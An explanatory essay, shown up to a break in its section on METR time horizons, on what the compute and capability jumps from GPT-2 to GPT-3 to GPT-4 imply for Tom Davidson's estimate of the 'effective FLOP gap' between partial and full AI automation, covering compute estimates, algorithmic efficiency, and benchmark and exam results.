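# What the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 say about the compute needed to go from partial to full automation

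## What is being estimated, and why GPT generations are used as evidence

The effective FLOP gap is how many times as much computing, after allowing for better algorithms, it takes to train AI that can do all of the economy's cognitive work as to train AI that can do a fifth of it. It is used to study how fast AI might go from partial to full automation. Tom Davidson defined the gap this way while at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his best guess was about 10,000 times, and he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

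Nobody has trained an AI that can do all cognitive work, so people have to estimate the compute needed to go from partial to full automation from indirect evidence. Some of that evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released between 2019 and 2023. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took very roughly a hundred times as much compute to train as the model before. People outside OpenAI could use all three, so they can judge for themselves how much better a hundredfold increase made the models, and then guess how many more improvements of that size full automation would need.

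### The terms

Forecasters count such multiples in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Davidson's answer is about 4 OOMs, within a range of 1 to 8. OOMs add across successive increases, so a tenfold increase (1 OOM) followed by a hundredfold increase (2 OOMs) makes 3 OOMs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication.

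Effective compute corrects that count for progress in algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a FLOP spent with later methods is worth more than a FLOP spent with earlier ones. Davidson takes the algorithms of 2020 as his yardstick:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with algorithms three times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This accounting rests on Davidson's large assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with 2020 methods if experts had two to five years to experiment with it. Every later discovery then only reduces the compute needed. The formula doesn't account for a wholly new approach to AI, and Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments among its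 limitations.

Task share is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. Davidson's idea of a cognitive task is broad: any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's work qualifies in part, since looking at the leak and deciding what to do about it are cognitive even though turning the wrench is physical. To add up tasks as different as proofreading and medical advice, he weights each by what people earned doing it in 2020:

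weight of a task = earnings of everyone while doing that task ÷ all earnings

A bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour and spends 400 hours a year reconciling accounts adds $12,000 to that task's weight. Fixing the weights at 2020 matters because automation tends to reduce what people earn from a task. With current wages as weights, the share of work AI can do could appear to fall just after it takes over a line of work. However, a fixed date leaves out tasks created later, which Davidson acknowledges is a weakness.

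A task counts only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organisations could finish the adaptation within a year of making it a priority. If a system writes good presentations only from plans in a special format, and every firm would need years of reorganisation to produce such plans, the task does not count. A task that meets both conditions counts even if no firm has handed it over to AI.

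Davidson pays little attention to the cost of running the AI. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimates that rented chips could already match the processing speed of a human brain for about $10 an hour, so he expects AI to be cheaper than people at a task soon after it can do the task. He allows that the first capable systems may be expensive to run. He distinguishes "readily perform" from "readily automate", which also requires enough chips to run a replacement for every person doing the task.

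The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them. In Davidson's central scenario, the 20 percent system needs 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms and the 100 percent system needs 10³⁶, a gap of 4 OOMs.

Davidson calls starting at 20 percent fairly arbitrary, but he has reasons for not starting lower or higher. AI might reach 5 percent through one or two isolated successes, such as automating driving, which would be little evidence of general ability. Reaching 20 percent that way would be hard. By 50 percent, AI may already have transformed the world, so a measure that started there would miss much of the change it was meant to time. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so Davidson values a fifth of that work at around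 $10 trillion a year. In mid-2022 he thought no existing system was close to automating that much.

### A landscape under rising water

Davidson explains the gap with a metaphor from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that advancing computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. The flood began in the lowlands half a century before the paper, when machines displaced human calculators and record clerks.

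In Davidson's version of the map, area represents economic value, so a task that brought in 1 percent of earnings in 2020 covers 1 percent of the map. Height represents a task's difficulty for AI, measured as the effective compute needed to train a system that can readily perform it. The water level is the effective compute used in the largest training run so far. The effective FLOP gap is the rise in water level between covering a fifth of the map and covering all of it.

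A small made-up example shows what the width depends on. Picture an economy of ten equally valuable tasks, of which the two easiest become feasible at 10³² FLOP or less. If the other eight are spread out up to 10³⁶, the gap is 4 OOMs. If all eight sit on a plateau at 10³³, the gap is 1 OOM, although the starting point is the same. How the tasks are arranged between the waterline and the summit makes no difference to the width, while the hardest task makes all the difference. That is awkward for anyone estimating the gap, because the hardest tasks are the ones for which current models offer the least evidence. (Davidson softens this a little by asking for roughly 100 percent of tasks.)

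He gives arguments for both a large and a small gap in compute between partial and full automation. One would expect a large gap if AI has large advantages over people at some tasks and none at others. AI benefits from abundant training data, answers that are easy to check, and work that rewards memorising a great deal. Tasks without those features could remain unautomated for a long time.

The argument for a plateau comes from the word "readily", because firms may find it impractical to automate a job piecemeal. Davidson illustrates this with a toy model in which there are 100 small tasks, every job requires 90 of them, and automating part of a job isn't useful until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, almost nothing changes in any job for a long while, and then partial and full automation arrive close together across the whole economy. In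 this model, an AI that can do a fifth of paid work is already most of the way to doing all of it.

The width of the gap matters because of what follows from it. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the passage from AI with large but limited economic effects to AI that could do everything, and Davidson's framework makes its length a matter of distance and speed:

takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run

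How quickly the gap is crossed depends on spending on training, the amount of compute a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. In his simplest calculation, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes about eight years, though he expects AI to shorten this by helping with AI research along the way. He ranks the gap as the second most important input to his model, after the total compute needed for full automation.

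A short takeoff would leave little time to respond to early warnings, or to do safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. It would also make one developer more likely to pull far ahead, because rivals would have less time to catch up. But a wider gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation has a drawback too, because if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, useful partial automation comes earlier, speeds up research sooner, and so brings full automation forward.

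### Three generations of GPT

Neither the threshold for partial automation nor the one for full automation can be measured directly. Davidson concedes that task share is hard to measure, and that metrics of this sort risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". He could, however, observe how much models improved when their developers gave them more compute.

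The GPT models suit that purpose better than most. One company built them all and trained each of them, basically, to predict the next word of a text. The main change between the early generations was scale, so more compute plausibly explains most of the improvement. People could also try the models side by side. Some of Davidson's other evidence comes from animal brains and human IQ, and to use it he must first assume something about how brains compare with neural networks. The GPT comparison doesn't need that assumption, but it relies on people's impressions of the models.

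OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it wrote a continuation that could stay coherent for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. With the right prompt it could also attempt translation, summaries and simple questions, though specialised systems did better. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared misuse, then released larger ones in stages through the year.

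OpenAI followed with GPT-3 in mid-2020, which had 175 billion parameters. Approved developers could access it over the internet and build products on it. Users could now often set the model a task by giving it a few examples. Given three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, it would supply the missing French. It could also draft an email or a short piece of code. The first version wasn't specifically trained to follow instructions, though, so a good answer often depended on how cleverly the user worded the prompt.

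OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. Users could ask it in ordinary language for a working program or an explanation of a legal clause, then ask it to fix its mistakes. OpenAI had tuned it on human feedback, so some of the improvement users noticed did not come from a bigger training run. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders have had to estimate both. Many people had already used ChatGPT's original model, GPT-3.5, which came out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the improvement they saw was less than a full generation.

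### The jump Davidson had in front of him

Davidson's argument about language models uses only the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He guessed that about two more improvements of similar size would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them. He wrote much of the *Takeoff speeds report* in 2022, and it refers to the largest training run "as of July 2022", eight months before GPT-4 came out. The draft became public in January 2023. Open Philanthropy published his summary that June, three months after GPT-4's release, but the comparison still stopped at GPT-3. Other people added the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a second example of the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute.

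Davidson also held his best guess loosely. In spring 2023, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* that giving AI "a 10x bigger brain" could easily be enough to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent, and that he thought of this as the default. By his report's conversion, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the training compute, or 2 OOMs, which is half his published best guess. The written estimate should carry at least as much weight as an off-the-cuff intuition. Both fall inside his range of 1 to 8 OOMs, and the gap between them gives a fair idea of how much one person's judgement can move the answer. GPT-4 provides a second improvement on which to base that judgement, if one can establish how much compute went into it.

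## Measuring the compute in each jump

OpenAI published training compute only for GPT-3, which its 2020 paper gave as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists the same number in its database, and *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast made before GPT-4's release, used it as a starting point. Outsiders have had to estimate the compute for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Raw compute

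Where a developer has disclosed enough, the most reliable method is to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to how it fills in the database, gives a rule of thumb for language models like these:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text × passes over the text

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The rule multiplies by 6 because the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read roughly 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the published figure.

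The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second each. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak. At 30 percent, training ImageGPT took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

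Epoch AI had to use the hardware method for GPT-4 and currently lists the result as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI never disclosed the chips or the training time, so both inputs come from second-hand reports. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of Epoch's least certain class of estimate, which has a 90 percent confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that interval means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from 2 to 2,000 times GPT-3's compute.

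That band is probably too wide for this model. Inflection, a rival developer, reported training Inflection-2.5 on 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for its weaker predecessor. Dividing 10²⁵ by 0.4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, close to Epoch's estimate. This is weak evidence, since Inflection may have relied on the same reports about GPT-4's compute as everyone else.

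GPT-2 is a smaller model but its compute is not much better known. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates:

- An unsourced claim about the hardware, 256 of Google's TPU chips for about two days, implies 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Counting operations gives 1.9 × 10²⁰, but only for a single pass over the text, and OpenAI made several.
- DeepMind used about 2.5 × 10²¹ to train a model of the same size on 14 times as much data.
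- Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and his colleagues also put GPT-2 at 2.5 × 10²¹, though dynomight couldn't work out how they got there.

dynomight settles on 10²¹. A higher figure of about 4 × 10²¹ circulates too. The table below uses Sevilla's number, since the other two figures are also Epoch's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
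| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2.5 × 10²¹ | Outside estimate | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | Published by OpenAI | about 126 (2.1 OOMs) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate | about 67 (1.8 OOMs) |

With the 4 × 10²¹ figure for GPT-2, the increase to GPT-3 falls to 79 times, and with dynomight's 10²¹ it rises to 314. "Roughly a hundredfold" is therefore a fair description of both jumps. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a matching figure of around 100 times for each whole-numbered OpenAI generation up to GPT-4. The difference between 126 and 67 is not meaningful, because the uncertainty in the GPT-2 and GPT-4 estimates is much larger.

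Mixing sources can throw a ratio off by a factor of 2, because some count a multiplication and an addition done together as one operation, while Epoch counts two. The hardware method also depends on the numerical precision the chips used, which developers often don't report. For one medical language model in Epoch's guide, not knowing the precision could change the estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch records the compute for fine-tuning, the extra training after the main run, in a separate column, so the figure of 67 excludes any compute OpenAI used to tune GPT-4 on human feedback.

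### From raw compute to effective compute

The raw ratio misses whatever researchers learned about using compute between one model and the next. To include it, multiply:

effective ratio = raw ratio × efficiency ratio

The efficiency ratio is the compute that older methods needed for a result divided by the compute that newer methods need for the same result. If researchers at the time of GPT-3 could have matched GPT-2 with a third of the compute, the ratio is 3. For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Davidson uses the round numbers of 100 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency. Together they give about 300 times the effective compute, or 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 OOMs.

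The raw ratio can at least be estimated from chips and word counts. The efficiency ratio is harder. As Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report*, one would ideally track how much compute it would take to train fully capable AI at different dates. What researchers can track is how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on some benchmark. They turn that into an annual pace, and forecasters then compound the pace over the time between two models:

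efficiency ratio = annual pace ^ years between the models

GPT-3 was released 16 months after GPT-2 was announced, and GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3. At a rate of 3x per year, efficiency improves about 4.3x over the first interval and about 20x over the second.

Published estimates of the pace vary a good deal. In image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, uses 3 times a year in *The case for AGI by 2030*. The next table applies these rates to the raw ratios above. To show the extremes, the top row assumes no progress in algorithms and the bottom row doubles Todd's pace.

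| Assumed pace per year | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw compute only) | 126 (2.1 OOMs) | 67 (1.8 OOMs) | 8,400 (3.9 OOMs) |
| 1.7 | 255 (2.4 OOMs) | 290 (2.5 OOMs) | 73,000 (4.9 OOMs) |
| 2.5 | 430 (2.6 OOMs) | 830 (2.9 OOMs) | 350,000 (5.5 OOMs) |
| 3 | 540 (2.7 OOMs) | 1,400 (3.1 OOMs) | 750,000 (5.9 OOMs) |
| 6 | 1,400 (3.1 OOMs) | 9,200 (4.0 OOMs) | 13 million (7.1 OOMs) |

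The estimate for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is the most sensitive to the assumed pace of algorithmic progress, because that step took twice as long and any error in the pace compounds over more time. The step is 1.8 OOMs if algorithms didn't improve and 4.0 OOMs if they improved sixfold a year. Davidson's best guess for the entire effective FLOP gap is also 4 OOMs. Davidson's threefold algorithmic improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3 amounts to about 2.3 times a year, which is within the range of published estimates.

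Release dates are also only a proxy for when developers settle on their methods, which happens months earlier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, dating GPT-4 seven months earlier nearly halves its efficiency ratio.

Todd estimates the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 300,000 times, or 5.5 OOMs, meaning that GPT-4's chips could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 that many times in the three months they spent on GPT-4. This roughly matches the table, but it is much larger than the general trend he gives a few lines earlier would predict. In that trend, compute for leading models grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, or twelvefold together, which comes to about 21,000 times over four years. The estimates differ because OpenAI's compute grew about ninefold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4, more than twice as fast as the trend for leading models.

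GPT-2 used little training compute for its date. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, DeepMind's Go-playing systems had already passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, two years before GPT-2 and well above its compute. Part of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore OpenAI catching up to a scale that was already affordable. Comparing the compute of the actual models gives a better estimate of a jump than applying an industry growth rate to the years between them.

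### GPT-3 had too little to read

The efficiency ratio assumes that methods improve steadily from one model to the next. With GPT-3, one of them got worse.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. They recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. This is compute-optimal scaling, often called Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on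 about 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed the larger GPT-3, which trained on fewer than two.

How much less efficient this made GPT-3 depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two recipes mathematically in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found almost no difference for small models, which is roughly why Kaplan's team had missed it. The difference grows with compute, and they estimated that switching recipes gives a gain of about 3.7 times at the scale of 2023 models.

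GPT-3 was smaller than the 2023 models, so the factor by which it wasted compute was probably a bit below 3.7, but that figure is close enough for a rough calculation. If OpenAI had split the budget well, it could have reached GPT-3's performance with about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-2 was small enough that it wasted little compute. Adjusting for this waste reduces the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 from a factor of 126 to about 34. If OpenAI split GPT-4's budget well, which it has never confirmed, the adjustment increases the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 from a factor of 67 to about 250.

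GPT-3's undertraining doesn't change the total gain in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it shifts some of that gain from the first jump to the second. This matters for estimates based only on the first jump, such as Davidson's. The undertraining roughly cancels the factor of 3 he allowed for better algorithms, so the improvement in GPT-3 may have come from about 2 OOMs of effective compute rather than 2.5.

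Compute-optimal scaling is an improvement in algorithms, and estimates of annual algorithmic progress that run to 2023 already include it. Applying a factor of 2.5 or 3 a year from those estimates and then multiplying by another 3.7 would count it twice.

### Gains made after training

OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, but not GPT-2 or the first GPT-3. This tuning therefore doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the differences between GPT-3 and GPT-4 reflect both a larger training run and the tuning that followed it.

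Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to state post-training gains in units of compute. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model with some amount of compute, C, and measure its score on a benchmark.
2. Apply the post-training technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate how much compute, C′, a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.

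The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C. If tuning improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This extra training used about 0.1 percent as much compute as the model's original training run. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was at least 20. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20.

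One cannot simply multiply the effective ratio by a gain of this kind, because the gain varies enormously with the benchmark. InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. If tuning helped GPT-4 as much, the raw step of 67 times from GPT-3 would become 260,000 times for following instructions. It would stay at 67 on the many benchmarks where tuning did nothing, so neither figure is the size of the jump.

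Davidson and colleagues pointed out that post-training techniques often help in one domain, while extra training compute tends to help in most domains, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful as five times the compute. They ran no experiments of their own and estimated the gains from results in other papers, where models often differed in more than the technique. They had little confidence in any single figure.

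A better method is to compare a tuned GPT-3 with a tuned GPT-4, or two untuned models, so that the compute ratio and the observed improvement describe roughly the same change. Comparing the GPT-3 of 2020 with the GPT-4 that people used through ChatGPT, and crediting the whole improvement to 67 times the compute, overstates the effect of the added compute.

### One multiplier may not fit every scale

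Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better algorithm increases effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. An unsigned review of Davidson's draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, disputes this. Its example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind all the GPT models.

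Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had measured how the two kinds of network improve with compute, using speech data. Once one sets aside the error that no model could remove, the remaining error falls as a power of compute. For LSTMs the power was −0.167 and for transformers it was −0.197. The two were equally good at C₀ = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Setting their errors equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

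LSTM compute ÷ C₀ = (transformer compute ÷ C₀) ^ 1.18

The 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167, so a transformer's advantage grows as training compute to the power 0.18. If the speech result applied to language models, which is a stretch, that advantage would be a factor of about 3 at GPT-2's scale, 8 at GPT-3's and 17 at GPT-4's.

The reviewer was more interested in how the advantage of transformers would grow in future training runs. It grows by another factor of about 150 between 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs at the time, and the 10³⁶ FLOP that Davidson's central scenario requires for full automation. Anyone who measured the advantage in 2022 and assumed it would stay the same would underestimate it by that factor. With three more breakthroughs of the same kind, the error would be a factor of several million.

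This also means that the size of a jump depends on which algorithm the estimator measures efficiency against. GPT-3 used 126 times as much transformer compute as GPT-2. In LSTM compute, the same jump is about 300 times, which is 126 raised to the power 1.18.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea on language. They trained transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, they estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

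The reviewer was right about LSTMs and transformers. But Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and it scaled almost exactly like the modern one. Together, the later improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of 10, and that factor was about the same at every size they tried. OpenAI built all three GPT models on transformers, so a single multiplier looks fairly safe between GPT-2 and GPT-4, apart from the shift to compute-optimal scaling. It is less safe over the longer distance to full automation, because somebody may invent an architecture with a better exponent.

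The results also suggest that a pace of 3 times a year is too high for these three models. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 of that. They attributed a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which came before GPT-2 and so can't have contributed to the improvement from one GPT model to the next. Dividing it out leaves a factor of about 9.5 for everything since. Spread over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, that is about 1.7 times a year. The second row of the table uses this rate, which gives 4.9 OOMs for the two jumps together.

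Their count leaves out improvements in tokenisers, which split text into tokens, and in the selection of training data, because they found the evidence on both too uncertain. By the estimates they cite, the two together might contribute up to another factor of 5, which would raise the total to about 5.6 OOMs. OpenAI may also have used unpublished methods. The largest transformer in the experiments was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, so every figure at the scale of the GPT models is an extrapolation. Even so, a total of 5 to 5.5 effective OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or a little over 2.5 per jump, is easier to defend than the 5.9 that comes from assuming a threefold gain each year.

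### Keep to one unit

A jump is therefore about 2 OOMs of raw compute or about 2.5 to 3 OOMs of effective compute. An estimate that multiplies the number of jumps by the OOMs per jump can use either measure, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

The effective FLOP gap is measured in effective compute, while the well-known "hundredfold" increase per jump is in raw compute, so it is easy to compare the two by mistake. Suppose someone judges that two more jumps would take AI from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Those jumps come to between 5 and 6 OOMs of effective compute, compared with Davidson's best guess of 4. Counting only raw compute, at 2 OOMs per jump, gives 4 OOMs and makes the estimate appear to match his.

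The error carries over into takeoff times. At Todd's growth rates, effective compute rises 12 times a year, or about 1.1 OOMs, and raw compute rises 4 times a year, or 0.6 OOMs. Dividing 4 raw OOMs by the effective growth rate mixes the two units and gives a little under four years. Measured consistently, the same two jumps take about five years in effective compute and between six and seven in raw compute. These two estimates differ because OpenAI scaled up its compute faster than Todd's trend, so its jumps relied more on raw compute and less on better algorithms than jumps at the trend rate would.

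## Measuring what improved with each jump

OpenAI multiplied its training compute by roughly the same factor in each jump. The size of the improvement is harder to measure because it depends on the test and the units of the score. On most scales, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 1.3 to 4.3 times as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but one defensible way of scoring makes the earlier improvement larger.

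### A knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores about 25 percent, and crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5 percent. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent, based on people at the 95th percentile of the real exams where it had such data and on an educated guess where it didn't.

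| Model | MMLU score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | Fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | Untuned, up to five solved questions in the prompt |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | Five solved questions in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | Untuned, five solved questions in the prompt |

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested under nearly the same conditions, since neither had been tuned on human feedback and both were given a few solved questions first.

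Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU with prompting alone, but they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on other multiple-choice questions, including about 1,800 set aside from MMLU itself. The versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so with prompting alone it would almost certainly have scored about 25 percent too. With fine-tuning, it scored 32.4 percent, higher than a version of GPT-3 nearly nine times its size.

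Testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same way would therefore widen the gap between them. With prompting for both, the scores go from about 25 to 43.9 percent, a gain of about 19 points instead of 11.5. With fine-tuning for both, GPT-3 would probably have scored well above 43.9, because UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model with only 11 billion parameters, reached 48.9 percent. The difference in method is easy to miss in DeepMind's Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which lists the GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores in one column and labels only GPT-3's with the method.

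Scores on individual subjects also varied widely around the average. GPT-3 scored 69 percent on US foreign policy and 26 percent on college chemistry. It did better at college mathematics (35 percent) than at elementary mathematics (29.9 percent), although people learn elementary mathematics first.

### Exams written for people

OpenAI's technical report compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 34 exams and coding tests. It has no results for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the comparison covers only part of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

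For most exams, OpenAI developed its multiple-choice prompts on one practice paper and then tested the model once on a second paper. Paid graders marked the formal essays. OpenAI converted the total scores to percentiles using score distributions for human candidates.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0th to 7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) |
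| LSAT, for law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| SAT reading and writing | 670 of 800 (about 87th) | 710 of 800 (about 93rd) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th to 19th) | 30 of 150 (6th to 12th) |

The same change of model raised the bar exam score from near the bottom of the human range to near the top, left the GRE essay score unchanged, and slightly lowered the AMC 10 score. The improvement on ordinary requests was in between. OpenAI showed human raters both models' answers to 5,214 prompts sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's developer service, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 percent of them.

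OpenAI gave the exams to the version of GPT-4 that it had tuned on human feedback, so tuning could have produced some of the gain. Tuning apparently made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions, where the untuned model averaged 73.7 percent and the tuned one 74.0 percent. OpenAI could not fairly compare the two models on essays, because tuning makes a model better at following the instruction to write one.

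A model may also have seen the questions during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for three 50-character snippets of each exam question, reran each exam without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. This check would miss a reworded copy of a question. Some contamination was deliberate, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, to improve its mathematical reasoning. GPT-4's GSM-8K score of 92.0 percent, up from 57.1 percent for GPT-3.5, is therefore poor evidence of what more compute does.

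### The dispute over the bar exam

The most widely discussed result was GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez challenged it in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the same exam, summarises his objections.

The main problem with GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam is the comparison group, which was people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing the previous July, and they score well below the usual candidate. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would place below the 69th percentile in a July sitting. He put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed.

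He also objected to the essay marking, because the team that ran the exam for OpenAI hadn't used bar examiners' standard rubrics. He could reproduce GPT-4's multiple-choice score, but on essays alone he put the model at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, also raised the issue of contamination and complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it checked the bar questions for it. OpenAI's appendix does list the bar exam among its checks and reports no matches, but outsiders can't verify that without the training data.

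Martínez's correction also shrinks the measured gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from about 80 percentile points to between 52 and 62. The new figure is a range because GPT-3.5's score of 213, which would also rank lower among first-time candidates, could fall anywhere from the bottom to the 10th percentile. In exam marks, the gain is still 85 points out of 400, if one accepts the essay marks.

The multiple-choice part of the bar exam allows a rough comparison with GPT-3. On MMLU's professional law questions, GPT-3 scored little better than chance. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), which tested GPT-3.5 on the exam's real format, found that it scored well above chance but about 17 percentage points below human candidates.

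### How long a task can the model do?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a scale that covers all three models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

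Most of the tasks are software projects that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. Almost all are far too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so METR wrote 66 short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files most likely contains a password.

The horizon comes from fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

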